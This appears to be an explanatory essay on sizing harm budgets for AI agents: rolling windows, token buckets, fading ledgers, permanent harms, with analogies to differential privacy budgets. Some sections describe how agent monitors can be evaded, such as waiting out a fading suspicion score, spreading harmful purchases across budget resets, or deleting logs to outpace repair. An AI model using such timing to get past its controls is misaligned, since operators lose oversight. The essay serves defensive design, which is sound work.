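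The law also applies to each kind of harm separately. If the agent makes two wrong emails and one bad cloud setting every day, the emails contribute 2 × 14 = 28 points on average and the settings 3 × 1 = 3. Together they use 31 of the 60 points, which leaves room for five exposed records at 5 points each. The law gives no finite average for the records because their harm is permanent.

Little's law also limits the long-run rate of harm, whatever the window. Average outstanding harm can't exceed its peak, so an agent that never goes above 60 points of 14-day harm can't add more than 60/14, or about 4.3, points a day on average. If a vendor promises a higher long-run rate under the same limit, either the harms last less than 14 days or the agent will exceed the limit.

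### Choosing the window and the cap together

To stay within the limit with a daily reset, the company divides 60 by 15 and sets the cap at 4 points a day. With a rolling window of 14 days, the multiplier is 1, so the cap can be the full 60. Both budgets allow similar sustained rates, 4 and about 4.3 points a day. But the 14-day budget lets the agent use 60 points in one day, 15 times the daily cap.

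For several windows, the table gives the largest cap that keeps 14-day harm within 60 points. The last column shows how much the agent could charge within a few minutes. For a fixed window, this includes charges just before and just after a reset.

| Window | Largest cap | Sustained rate per day | Most in a few minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1 day | 4 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Fixed, 7 days | 20 | 2.9 | 40 |
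| Fixed, 14 days | 30 | 2.1 | 60 |
| Rolling, 1 day | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Rolling, 7 days | 30 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Rolling, 10 days | 30 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Rolling, 14 days | 60 | 4.3 | 60 |
| Rolling, 28 days | 60 | 2.1 | 60 |

A longer window isn't safer by itself. If a company moves from a daily reset to a fixed 14-day window and keeps the same sustained rate of 4 points a day, the cap becomes 56 points and the agent could reach 112 points of outstanding harm. To stay within the limit with a fixed 14-day window, the company has to halve its sustained rate.

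A 10-day rolling window does worse than a 7-day or 14-day one. Like the 7-day window, it allows harm from two full budgets to be outstanding at once, but the agent has to wait longer for each budget. Rolling windows that divide evenly into the time the harm lasts avoid this drawback.

The rolling 14-day window is the easiest to explain without arithmetic. Each charge expires exactly when its harm ends, so the ledger always shows the outstanding harm, and the company can set the cap at the most outstanding harm it will tolerate.

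#### How large a burst to allow

A rolling one-day window with a cap of 4.3 points has the same sustained rate as the 14-day window and a far smaller burst, but the agent can sustain that rate only if its work arrives evenly, because unused points don't carry over. Suppose the company sends renewal notices once a month, which takes 20 points in a day. The 14-day budget can cover this, but the daily budget would spread the notices over five days, even if the agent had used nothing for the previous two weeks.

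The larger burst is dangerous because people take time to notice mistakes. The company may need two days to learn of a wrong email, and that period can span three calendar days. An agent with a daily cap of 4 points could therefore cause at most 12 points of harm before anyone learned of the first mistake. An agent with 60 points for 14 days could use all of them on the first morning and then have no budget left for two weeks.

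Mohammadi found a similar effect when simulating 50 purchasing agents that shared a budget. With a budget equal to the tolerated loss, all routine purchases went through until a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once. Only 14% of the purchases in that burst fit within the budget, but later purchases had to wait for the next refill. Letting someone approve up to 50 purchases per window outside the budget restored 93% of the later work, but added $75,000 of recorded exposure on top of the $250,000 tolerance.

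Short windows, by contrast, can let through harm that is spread over time. In another of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker spread harmful purchases over three windows, and a budget that reset with each window let 72% of them through. A company can run both a short window, which Mohammadi says limits bursts, and a longer one to limit attacks spread over time.

Some systems let the operator set the burst and the rate separately. A *token bucket*, as *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes it, fills at a steady rate up to a maximum size, and each action takes tokens out. Unused tokens accumulate and permit a later burst. If the bucket holds *b* points and refills by *r* points a day, an agent can use at most *b* + *rD* points in *D* days. With a tolerance of 60 and harm that lasts 14 days, a bucket of 18 points that refills by 3 a day meets the limit exactly,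 since 18 + 3 × 14 = 60. At the same tolerance, each point added to the bucket's size lowers the allowed refill rate by 1/14 of a point a day.

#### When the charge is an average

All these limits apply to charges, and actual harm can be higher. At the average charge of 0.02 points per email, 60 points allow 3,000 emails. On average 60 of these will be wrong, but if errors are independent, a little under half of such batches will have more than 60.

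If a company means 60 to be a firm limit, it should therefore charge more than the average or set a lower cap. In Mohammadi's simulation, the average purchase lost 25% of its value, but Mohammadi charged the budget 52%, a loss that only one purchase in twenty exceeded. Actual losses settled at about half the tolerance. When Mohammadi halved the charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs.

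### When harms last for different lengths of time

Real wrong emails don't all matter for 14 days. Suppose the company has followed 100 of them to the end:

| Persistence | Emails | Share ended by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 | 30% |
| 2 days | 20 | 50% |
| 4 days | 20 | 70% |
| 7 days | 12 | 82% |
| 10 days | 9 | 91% |
| 14 days | 4 | 95% |
| 30 days | 5 | 100% |

Any single window will now be too short for some emails and too long for others. Let *u* be the penalty for each day the ledger no longer counts a point of harm that is still going on, and *o* the penalty for each day it still counts a point of harm that has ended. With a window of *w* days, the penalty for a point of harm that lasts *X* days is *u*(*X* − *w*) if the harm outlasts the window and *o*(*w* − *X*) if it ends sooner.

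To find the cheapest window, consider making it one day longer. Write *F*(*w*) for the share of harms that have ended within *w* days. For the remaining share, 1 − *F*(*w*), the extra day saves *u*, because the ledger remembers a live harm for longer. For the share *F*(*w*), it adds *o*. Lengthening the window therefore pays as long as

*u* × (1 − *F*(*w*)) > *o* × *F*(*w*),

which is the same as *F*(*w*) < *u*/(*u* + *o*). The company should stop at the first day on which the share of ended harms reaches *u*/(*u* + *o*).

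This is the solution to the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) gives the same ratio, with the cost of a missed sale in place of *u* and the cost of an unsold copy in place of *o*. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) covers whole-number choices, such as a window measured in whole days.

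If a day of forgetting live harm is 9 times as bad as a day of remembering ended harm, the ratio is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The share of emails that have stopped mattering is 82% by day 7 and 91% by day 10, so the best window is 10 days. The next table checks this by adding up the days for all 100 emails, counting each forgotten day 9 times and each unnecessary day once.

| Window | Days of live harm forgotten | Days of ended harm remembered | Total cost |
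|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 430 | 0 | 3,870 |
| 7 days | 170 | 340 | 1,870 |
| 10 days | 116 | 586 | 1,630 |
| 14 days | 80 | 950 | 1,670 |
| 30 days | 0 | 2,470 | 2,470 |

A 14-day window costs only about 2% more than the best one, while a one-day window costs more than twice as much. The exact cost ratio therefore matters less than it might seem, and few companies could defend a figure of 9 to 1 against 12 to 1 anyway. It may help to ask the people responsible how many days of unnecessary blocking they would accept to avoid one day of unrecorded harm. A company that picks the 95% quantile is implicitly accepting 19 days of unnecessary blocking to avoid each day of unrecorded harm.

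The cheapest window doesn't guarantee that outstanding harm stays below 60. To hold that limit for emails that matter for 14 days, the company would need a cap of 30 with a rolling 10-day window, as the earlier table shows, but could use a cap of 60 with a 14-day window. I would choose 14 days here because it doubles the budget for a small extra cost.

Even then, the 5% of emails that stay harmful for 30 days will do so after their charges have left the ledger. If the agent uses the full 60 points every 14 days, the ledger will omit about 3.4 points of outstanding harm on average. Total outstanding harm will average only about 23 points, because the average email stays harmful for 5.3 days. The company could lower the cap to 55 to cover the average omission, but in the worst case every wrong email stays harmful for 30 days and outstanding harm reaches three full budgets.

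#### Records that stop too early

We can't use a cost ratio of 9 to 1 with the ten wrong emails from the earlier Kaplan–Meier example, because we know only that their 90% quantile is more than 20 days. A ratio of 3 to 1 requires only the 75% quantile, which is 14 days for those emails.

A newsvendor who sells out by noon has the same difficulty, because the seller knows how many papers people bought but not how many more they wanted. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) analyses a method for estimating how many papers to order, based on such records. The method uses only data from days when the seller had stocked more than the current estimate. The equivalent for a harm budget is to follow incidents for longer than the window under consideration, because a company that closes each incident when its charge expires will never find out that its window is too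 short.

### What too long a window costs

Suppose the company applies its rolling 14-day window to every mistake, and the agent misconfigures one cloud setting a day. Each error adds 3 points to the ledger and matters for one day. After two weeks the ledger holds 42 points for these errors, 39 of them for errors engineers have already fixed.

That leaves 18 of the 60 points for email. At 0.02 points each, the agent can send 900 emails in 14 days, or about 64 a day. If charges for cloud settings expired after one day, 57 points would be left for email, enough for about 204 a day. The long window prevents 140 emails a day without reducing outstanding harm, because the company would tolerate the harm from those emails.

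The simplest remedy is to give each kind of charge its own expiry time within one ledger. Email charges stay for 14 days and cloud charges for one day, and the cap of 60 applies to their sum. If each charge stays at least as long as its harm lasts, the ledger's total can't fall below the outstanding harm. This works only if the company classifies mistakes correctly.

A window that is too long may also lead staff to make the budget useless. If the agent keeps stopping because of problems that have already been repaired, staff have good reason to raise the cap or approve requests without reading them.

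### Where the assumption of linear costs fails

The quantile rule treats losses as linear, so the tenth day of forgotten harm counts as much as the first, and the sixtieth point as much as the fifth. Neither assumption quite holds for a harm budget. An unnecessary charge has no effect while the agent is far below its cap but prevents work once the cap is reached. Forgotten harm matters little when the total is 10 points but may be serious when it takes the total past 60.

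The best window changes if the penalty for an error grows faster than the error's length. Suppose the penalty grows with the square of the number of days, so that forgetting a harm for ten days is 100 times as bad as forgetting it for one. With the same 100 emails and weights of 9 and 1, the best window is about 13 days instead of 10, because the few emails that last 30 days count for much more. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) studies costs that rise in this way and finds that the best order generally has to be calculated numerically. In that model, the ratio between the two costs also matters less as they rise more steeply.

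The most worrying failure occurs when harms last longest at the time they are most numerous. In finance, this kind of link is called *wrong-way risk*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes how it can arise with agents when a capable attacker deletes logs and tries to act faster than the damage can be repaired, so that timely repair becomes less likely as the damage grows. It can also happen without an attacker. If a faulty template sends wrong emails to 2,000 customers, the support desk that normally corrects a mistake in a day may need weeks.

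Durations measured on ordinary days will then be too short. Mohammadi simulated a shared trigger that cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%, while the budget still used charges calculated for normal conditions. Actual losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the ledger stayed within its cap. A company should therefore measure separately how long harm lasted in its largest batches of mistakes. If those batches took much longer to repair, it should base the window on their durations, even though this will keep most ordinary charges on the ledger too long.

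## Choosing a half-life when charges fade gradually

A rolling 14-day window counts a wrong email in full for 14 days and then not at all. That suits a harm that ends on a known date, such as a wrong appointment time. Many harms shrink gradually instead, for example when a few more misled customers find the right information each day. A ledger can reflect this by reducing its charges at the same rate as the harm, and the designer must then choose a half-life instead of a window length.

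### How a fading ledger works

If charges halve every *h* days, a charge of *c* points that is *s* days old counts as

***c* × 2^(−*s*/*h*)**

points, and the ledger stands at the sum of these amounts. Because all charges shrink by the same factor, the software only has to store the total and the time of the last update. When a new charge arrives, it shrinks the old total for the time that has passed and adds the charge.

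An agent that uses 60 points in one morning has regained 2.9 points after a day, 17.6 after a week and 30 after two weeks. Under a rolling 14-day window, it would regain nothing for two weeks and then all 60 points at once.

One drawback is that a charge starts to fade immediately, perhaps before anyone knows of the mistake. With a half-life of one day, three quarters of a charge is gone after two days, and the example company may take that long to learn of a wrong email. A designer can avoid this by keeping each charge at full size for as long as a mistake usually takes to detect, and only then letting it fade. The software then has to store recent charges separately until they start to fade.

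### The ratio of the two half-lives

Suppose now the harm from a wrong email halves every *H* days, and the agent uses every point as soon as it becomes available, which keeps its ledger at the cap *B*. How much harm will be outstanding?

A quantity with a half-life of *h* days loses about 0.693/*h* of its size per day, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A full ledger therefore frees 0.693 × *B*/*h* points a day, and the agent turns them into new harm. Outstanding harm grows until the amount that ends each day equals the amount that the agent adds. If *X* is the harm at that level, then 0.693 × *X*/*H* = 0.693 × *B*/*h*, which gives:

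**Outstanding harm settles at *B* × *H*/*h***

Suppose the cap is 60 points and harm halves every 14 days. A ledger half-life of one day leads to 60 × 14/1 = 840 points of outstanding harm, and a half-life of 14 days leads to 60, though the ledger never shows more than 60 points in either case.

| Half-life of charges | New harm per day at the cap | Outstanding harm after 14 days | Level at which it settles |
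|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 41.6 | 450 | 840 |
| 3.5 days | 11.9 | 150 | 240 |
| 7 days | 5.9 | 90 | 120 |
| 14 days | 3.0 | 60 | 60 |
| 28 days | 1.5 | 45 | 30 |

The table assumes that the agent uses all 60 points at the start. With a 28-day half-life, harm begins at 60 and falls towards 30, so the company gives up half the sustained rate without lowering the peak.

Pharmacologists use the same balance for drugs. *A method to determine pharmacokinetic parameters based on andante constant-rate intravenous infusion* explains that when a drip delivers a drug at a constant rate and the body removes a fixed share of it per hour, the amount in the body rises to a plateau. It reaches that plateau after about four or five half-lives, according to *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins*. For harm with a half-life of 14 days, that is 8 to 10 weeks, so a two-week trial of the budget would show little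 more than half of the eventual total.

The same source gives a formula for doses at regular intervals, which covers an agent that works once a day. With a one-day half-life, the ledger falls from 60 points to 30 by the next morning, when the agent adds another 30. Daily doses of a drug with a 14-day half-life build up to 20.7 times a single dose, so outstanding harm peaks at 30 × 20.7, or about 621 points. This is less than 840 because the agent waits until the next morning to use points that become free during the day.

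If charges fade at least as fast as the harm, outstanding harm cannot exceed *B* × *H*/*h*, however the agent spends, where *B* is the budget, *H* is the half-life of the harm and *h* is the half-life of the charges. A ledger frees the most points when it is full, so outstanding harm is highest if the agent keeps it full. If charges fade more slowly than the harm, the ledger total is always at least as large as the outstanding harm, so the maximum is *B*.

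A short half-life can still be safe if the cap is small. Suppose the harm has a 14-day half-life and the company wants to hold it at 60 points. With a one-day half-life for charges, it would set the cap at 60/14, or about 4.3 points. The agent could then add about 3 points a day, the same as with a cap of 60 and a 14-day half-life for charges, but it couldn't use 60 points in one morning. As with rolling windows, the designer mainly chooses how large a burst to allow.

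### Reading a half-life from records

If a kind of harm has a constant half-life, the share still going on halves with each half-life that passes. The 100 wrong emails that the example company followed to the end don't quite fit this pattern. Half had stopped mattering after 2 days. At a constant half-life of 2 days, fewer than 1% would still matter after two weeks, but 5% did, and they lasted until day 30. The easy cases end first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to halve.

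There are two reasonable ways to choose a single figure for such a mixture:

- **Match the average.** A charge with half-life *h* counts for the equivalent of *h*/0.693 full days. The average email mattered for 5.3 days, so a half-life of 0.693 × 5.3, or about 3.7 days, makes the ledger agree with outstanding harm on average. It shows too much for recent emails and too little for old ones. On day 20 it counts about 2% of each charge, while 5% of the emails still matter.
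- **Match the tail.** With a half-life of 7 days, about 5% of a charge is left on day 30, and from the end of the first day the ledger never falls below the share of emails that still matter. The price is that the ledger shows nearly twice the actual harm on average, so the agent stops when only about 31 of the permitted 60 points are outstanding.

A company with few records should probably use the longer figure, because its records are most likely to lack the slow cases.

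Charges that fade gradually don't suit a harm that stays at full size and then stops. Suppose every wrong email matters fully for 14 days, and the company gives charges a 14-day half-life and a cap of 60 points. The agent can use 60 points on the first day and about 3 more each day as the charges fade. Just before the first emails stop mattering, the emails that still matter total almost 102 points. To keep that total within 60, the company would have to lower the cap to 35. With a rolling 14-day window, it could leave the cap at 60.

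### One half-life for two kinds of harm

The example agent also makes bad cloud settings, which engineers usually fix within a day. Suppose the harm from these halves every day and the harm from emails every 14 days. If the agent normally uses equal points on each, it may seem sensible to take the average and let all charges halve every 7.5 days. The result depends on what the agent actually does:

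| What the agent uses its points on | Outstanding harm with the ledger at 60 |
|---|---|
| Only wrong emails | 112 |
| Equal points on both | 60 |
| Only bad cloud settings | 8 |

The company may end up far above its limit in a week of heavy correspondence without the ledger showing it. The agent stops during a week of cloud maintenance even though only 8 points of harm are outstanding.

Even with equal points, the blended half-life fails when the agent pauses. At the cap, 56 of the 60 outstanding points come from emails and 4 from settings, because the settings' harm ends quickly. After a 30-day pause, the ledger has fallen below 4 points, but nearly 13 points of harm from emails remain. If the agent then spends up to the cap, outstanding harm rises to about 69 points.

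Keeping a separate total for each kind of harm fixes both problems, much as separate expiry times did for rolling windows. The total for emails halves every 14 days, the total for settings halves every day, and the company again applies the cap of 60 to their sum. If the half-lives are right, the sum equals the outstanding harm whatever the mix. A single total wouldn't work because nobody could later tell which part of it should fade at which rate.

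Adding the totals makes sense only if a point means the same thing in each ledger. Mohammadi allows for separate charges where money, data loss, availability and legal exposure have no common unit, though the simulations cover only money. Without a common unit, each ledger needs its own cap. Staff must also put each mistake in the right ledger, because an email charge entered in the cloud settings ledger fades 14 times too fast. An exposed record belongs in neither ledger because its harm has no half-life.

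### How long a faded score blocks an action

Any limit on a fading quantity lifts if the agent waits. The best test of this uses a suspicion score rather than a harm budget. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through many rounds without supervision. The safety software keeps a score between 0 and 1 for evidence that someone has compromised the agent, and it blocks certain actions while the score is at or above a threshold. In the fading version, the score after each round is either the new evidence or the old score multiplied by a factor below 1, whichever is larger.

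If no new evidence appears, the number of quiet rounds until the block lifts is

**log(score/threshold) ÷ log(1/factor), rounded down, plus 1**

With a score of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, the division gives 1.32, so the block lifts after two quiet rounds. The score is 0.56 after the first round and 0.392 after the second.

This wait is the same length however many rounds the agent runs. With these settings, any score below about 0.71 drops under the threshold after one quiet round, and the fading score then gives no more protection than one that resets every round.

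Wu and colleagues compared three versions of the score and kept everything else the same. In each ten-round episode, one warning sign with a score of 0.8 appeared early. After one, two or four quiet rounds, the agent attempted an action that the software should have blocked. The table shows how often the software let the action through, with 200 episodes for each figure.

| Version of the score | After 1 quiet round | After 2 | After 4 |
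|---|---|---|---|
| Resets every round | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Never fades after such a warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Once the block had lifted, the action went ahead exactly as often as in matched episodes without a warning sign. With the score that never fades, the agent still completed 97.0% to 97.5% of the matched actions.

A score that never fades has a serious drawback, however. In a separate availability test, the only fault was a signal that held the score high. With the full system, the agent completed all its work in none of these episodes, while the same agent without the outer controls completed every one. The full system also never stopped to call for the operator. The design has no safe way to lower the score, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it needs an explicit, authenticated clearance.

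#### What applies to a harm budget

Suppose a ledger is full at 60 points and the agent needs 5 points for its next action. It has to wait until the ledger fades to 55, which takes about 42 hours with a half-life of 14 days and about 3 hours with a half-life of one day.

But this wait isn't a loophole if harm fades as fast as its charges, because 5 points of harm have ended during those 42 hours and the company can tolerate 5 more. Evidence of compromise doesn't fade this way, because an agent that someone has tampered with is still compromised after two quiet rounds. So the case for a score that never fades doesn't apply to harms that end. Wu and colleagues also treat harm and compromise separately, since a legitimate deletion may go to review because of its impact but doesn't raise the score.

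The score also keeps only the larger of the old and new values, so ten small warnings in one round count as one, but a harm ledger has to add its charges. The percentages in the table don't apply to a harm ledger either, because they come from one run in simulated environments, with an action that this block was meant to stop.

An operator should keep suspicion of the agent out of the harm ledger. If a tampered file adds 5 points to the ledger, the warning fades along with the charges for last week's emails. A separate flag can restrict the agent until a person has investigated, even when it has plenty of budget left.

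### Fading and release rules in published designs

Some other designs also let only part of their evidence fade. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety software for finance agents that multiplies a risk score by 0.7 at each user turn, giving it a half-life of 1.9 turns. Three signals stop the fading for the rest of the session: a reference to something that no record supports, a fake test mode, and an approval code that doesn't exist.

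The factor of 0.7 follows from the scale of the scores. An isolated weak signal scores at most 0.30, so after one quiet turn it falls to at most 0.21, below the level at which the software warns the agent. Jia and colleagues set the factor by hand and didn't compare it with other values. *Safety Does Not Compose* also uses 0.7, but the two papers share several authors, so this isn't independent support. Neither paper derives the factor from how long any harm lasts.

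The finance software also adds up the risk scores of the agent's last five steps, and a stronger model checks the next action if the sum exceeds 1. Five steps scored 0.22 each add up to 1.1 and trigger the check, although no single step looks alarming. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise combines a fading average with a plain average over recent steps. The fading average picks up weak signs that persist, and the plain average still shows a brief rise without letting older evidence dominate. A harm budget can pair its short window for bursts with a long half-life in the same way.

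*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses an explicit half-life in clock time. An agent draws on a refilling budget for as long as it holds extra access rights, and every recent request raises the charge for the next one. In the worked example, a request adds 25% to the base charge for one made immediately afterwards, and this surcharge halves every 30 minutes. Other facts, such as whether the agent has read sensitive data, never fade during a session, because the data stay in its working context after it has given up the access. Parkinson and colleagues point out that their budget limits exposure rather than harm. A disclosure takes seconds, so they would forbid access if its misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

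Microsoft released a set of open-source controls for agents in April 2026 (*Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, 2026). One of them quarantines an agent after too many calls in a short time, too many failures in a row or too many refused requests. According to Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, the quarantine lifts after 15 minutes by default, or earlier if someone releases the agent by hand. That may be long enough for a faulty service to recover, but it doesn't measure the harm the agent did beforehand, so the end of a quarantine shouldn't clear any charges.

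The toolkit also has a trust score, from 0 to 1,000, that falls while an agent is idle. In the tutorial's example, it loses 2 points per hour without a positive signal. This makes the controls stricter over time, whereas a harm ledger makes them looser. Both can be right, because while an agent is idle for a long time, the operator knows less about it and old harms end.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores an agent's reliability over its last 50 actions. To gain more permissions, the agent has to stay above a threshold for the whole window, but it loses them immediately if its safety score drops below a minimum. This asymmetry is sensible, but the window's length in days depends on how often the agent acts.

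### Clock time and action counts

The *CircuitBreaker* in Resilience4j, a library for handling failing services, can measure its window as the last *N* calls or the last *N* seconds. The choice matters because an agent's workload can change a hundredfold between a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday.

A window that holds the last 50 actions covers five days if an agent takes 10 actions a day, but only 2.4 hours if it takes 500. The next table shows the same conversion for several published rules, counting each signal or user turn as one action. The second row is the average Microsoft uses to calculate trust. It gives each new signal a weight of 10%, so an old signal loses half its influence after 6.6 newer ones.

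| Rule | At 10 actions a day | At 500 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: window of 50 actions | 5 days | 2.4 hours |
| Microsoft: half-life of 6.6 signals | 16 hours | 19 minutes |
| Jia and colleagues: half-life of 1.9 turns | 4.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Parkinson and colleagues: half-life of 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Microsoft: quarantine | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

Counting actions is a reasonable way to judge reliability. Fifty actions give the same amount of evidence whether they took an hour or a month, while a 24-hour window may contain none after a holiday. Counts can also be used to decide when to involve a person. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article, reports that the coding agent asks its user for permission after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. This rule works at any speed because it depends on how often the agent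 has been blocked.

If the half-life is counted in actions, charges fade fastest when the agent is busiest and has the most opportunities to do more harm. The harm itself lasts just as long. A customer with the wrong renewal date stays misinformed no matter how many other emails the agent sends that day. Suppose a company wants a 14-day half-life and sets it at 1,400 actions because the agent takes about 100 a day. If the workload rises to 1,000 a day, the half-life shrinks to 1.4 days. If the agent then keeps its ledger at 60 points, outstanding harm rises toward 60 × 14/1.4 = 600 points.

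Harmless actions also make charges fade faster. If an agent reads 1,400 files after sending a bad email, the charge for that email halves even if nobody has corrected the harm. Counting only risky actions would reduce this effect, but charges would still fade faster when risky actions became more frequent.

Charges in a harm ledger should therefore fade with elapsed time. If the available software can count only actions, the operator has to size the window for the busiest period. At 500 actions a day, a window must span 7,000 actions to cover 14 days. In a quiet period with 10 actions a day, the same window would cover almost two years and block the agent over harms that ended long ago.

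## Harm that never ends: budgets without a reset

When an agent exposes a customer record, the harm is permanent, so the designer can't base the budget window on how long the harm lasts. Each time the budget resets, the agent can add to the total harm, which never falls.

In the example, an exposed record costs 5 points and the agent has 10 points a day, so it can expose two records every day without exceeding its budget. After 30 days it has exposed 60 records. Outstanding harm is then 300 points, five times the company's limit of 60, which it passed on the seventh day.

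### Every refill raises the total

Permanent harm adds up across budget windows. If the company grants *B* points every *W* days, the agent can cause about *B* × *T*/*W* points of harm in *T* days. A longer window makes the total rise more slowly, but it still passes any limit eventually. The same happens if used points decay with a half-life instead of resetting, because the decay keeps making points available again.

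The table assumes that the agent causes only this kind of harm and exposes another record whenever it has 5 points free.

| Budget | Passes 60 points | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, daily reset | Day 7 | 300 | 3,650 |
| 60 points, rolling 14 days | Day 15 | 180 | 1,620 |
| 60 points, half-life of 14 days | Day 2 | 145 | 1,095 |
| 60 points, no refill | Never | 60 | 60 |

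Calling the harm permanent is a slight exaggeration, since people die and some data go stale. But even if every exposed record mattered for only ten years, the daily budget would let outstanding harm climb to about 36,500 points before it levelled off.

### Apple's daily privacy budget

Engineers who collect statistics about people faced this problem before there were AI agents to limit. *Differential privacy* is a method of adding random noise to data so that engineers can learn about a group while hiding each member. Suppose a phone reports which emoji its owner used, but sometimes deliberately reports a wrong one. A single report reveals little about the owner, but reports from millions of phones show which emoji are popular. If one phone answers the same question every day, though, the noise averages out and the engineers can work out the owner's true answer.

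A report with a *privacy loss* of ε (epsilon) can multiply the odds that a guess about the person is correct by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for a loss of 1 and about 1.2 million for a loss of 14. The losses from separate reports add up, and the *privacy budget* is the cap an engineer sets on their sum. Like a leak, the loss is permanent, because nobody can make a company forget what it has learned.

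Apple began collecting some data with differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its privacy budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to find it, in *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each report had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total loss of 16 per day: 10 for links into apps, 4 for new words, and 1 each for emoji and search hints. This allowance renewed every 24 hours with no lifetime limit, so the possible loss was 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 480 after 30 days. App links didn't yet seem to work on the Mac, so the actual figure there was 6 a day, compared with 14 on iPhones.

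Unused allowance also carried over. If someone typed no emoji for 20 days and then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the computer would send ten reports that day and ten the next. The allowance worked like the token bucket described earlier, but with no maximum size.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of how repeated reports weaken privacy. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million medical condition, and their phone reports on it daily with a privacy loss of 14. Each report can multiply the odds that they have the condition by about 1.2 million. The first report could therefore bring the odds to roughly even, and the second could make the company receiving the reports virtually certain that they have it.

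Access Now, a digital rights organisation, concludes in its explainer *Differential privacy, part 2* that privacy budgets have to be permanent, meaning that anyone who has used one up should never be able to query the same data again. Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024) likewise object in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* that refreshing a budget multiplies the privacy loss by the number of refreshes in the worst case, for example if a company reuses old data.

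Google's Chrome browser had permanent budgets, according to Access Now's *Differential privacy, part 3*. For most metrics, one report had a privacy loss of 2.04, and all reports of the same value together could reach 4.39. But Chrome gave closely related metrics separate budgets. It reported a site's address once when a banner appeared and again when the user dismissed it, so a single visit drew on two budgets. A permanent budget protects much less if the same harm can draw on another one.

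#### Apple's reply

Apple told Wired that users had to opt in. It also disputed the researchers' figures, which added up losses from different kinds of data that Apple said it didn't correlate. It said that it built no profiles of individuals over time, discarded IP addresses and limited how long it stored data. Access Now puts the storage limit at three months, but one edition of Apple's overview, *Differential Privacy*, gives 18. The overview describes a budget for each contribution and a daily limit on contributions, but mentions no lifetime cap.

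Korolova answered that differential privacy is meant to protect people even if the company behaves badly, whereas Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing. In *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data*, Joseph, Ullman and colleagues find that repeated collection gives no meaningful privacy guarantee over long periods, but accept that Apple's extra steps may still protect people well. Access Now took much the same view.

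The dispute is about whether losses from different days add up. If Apple really can't link Monday's report to Tuesday's, adding the two days' losses overstates what it can learn. An agent's operator can't use this defence, because two records exposed on different days usually belong to two customers, and each leak harms its customer whether or not anyone links them.

### What happens when a permanent budget runs out

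A budget that never refills stops the growth, but it eventually stops the useful work too. In *But Can You Use It?*, Panavas, Snoke and colleagues (2024) consider systems that would let researchers query confidential government data. With a fixed budget, such a system eventually becomes defunct. Researchers normally explore data before they settle on an analysis, and every query uses up some of the budget. When Panavas and colleagues wrote, no government organisation had deployed an interactive system of this kind.

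*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a privacy budget for marketers' queries. The system refuses an analyst's queries once the budget is used up, but the budget covers only a set period, which is a month according to Ted in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. In *Big Bird* (2025), a privacy budget for web browsers, the software substitutes empty data when the budget runs out, so it keeps running but its reports lose their value.

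An agent can exhaust a permanent budget without doing any harm, because the operator charges for risk in advance. Suppose exposing a customer record counts for 5 points, and one email in 10,000 exposes one. The average charge is then 0.0005 points per email. At 200 emails a day, the agent uses only 0.1 points a day, but it exhausts a permanent budget of 60 points in 600 days. By then it has sent 120,000 emails and, on average, exposed 12 records. The budget stops the agent even if it has been more careful than average.

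#### Guarantees that slide or expire

Privacy researchers have sought guarantees for services that run indefinitely. *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*, by Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, points out that a traffic service can't be expected to shut down after a set time, and that hiding everything a person does over an endless series of statistics would take infinite noise. The paper proposes *w-event privacy*, which caps the total privacy loss in every run of *w* consecutive time steps. The University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms* calls w-event privacy the current gold standard for statistics that a service computes continuously.

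This is a rolling window, and it assumes that anything worth hiding fits inside one window. That is usually true of a single journey but not of a year's pattern of visits to a clinic. It doesn't assume that old data become harmless. A trip that fits inside the window keeps its protection forever, because the guarantee covers everything the service later publishes.

Longer windows make the statistics less accurate. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 drivers, of whom 98 want protection over at most four time steps and two want it over eight. If the service spreads its budget evenly, the average squared error is 32 with a window of four and 128 with a window of eight. Du and colleagues let each user choose a window so that meeting two drivers' needs doesn't quadruple the error for everyone.

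*Gradual privacy expiration* assumes that data become less sensitive with age. Andersson and colleagues give the example of a visit to a place, which may be more sensitive a minute later than a week later. Their guarantee therefore allows the privacy loss for each piece of data to grow as the data age. In one simple version, the loss grows with the logarithm of age, so it rises by about the same amount each time the age doubles. The loss grows far more slowly than it would with a fresh budget every day, but the assumption is wrong for a diagnosis that is just as sensitive ten years later.

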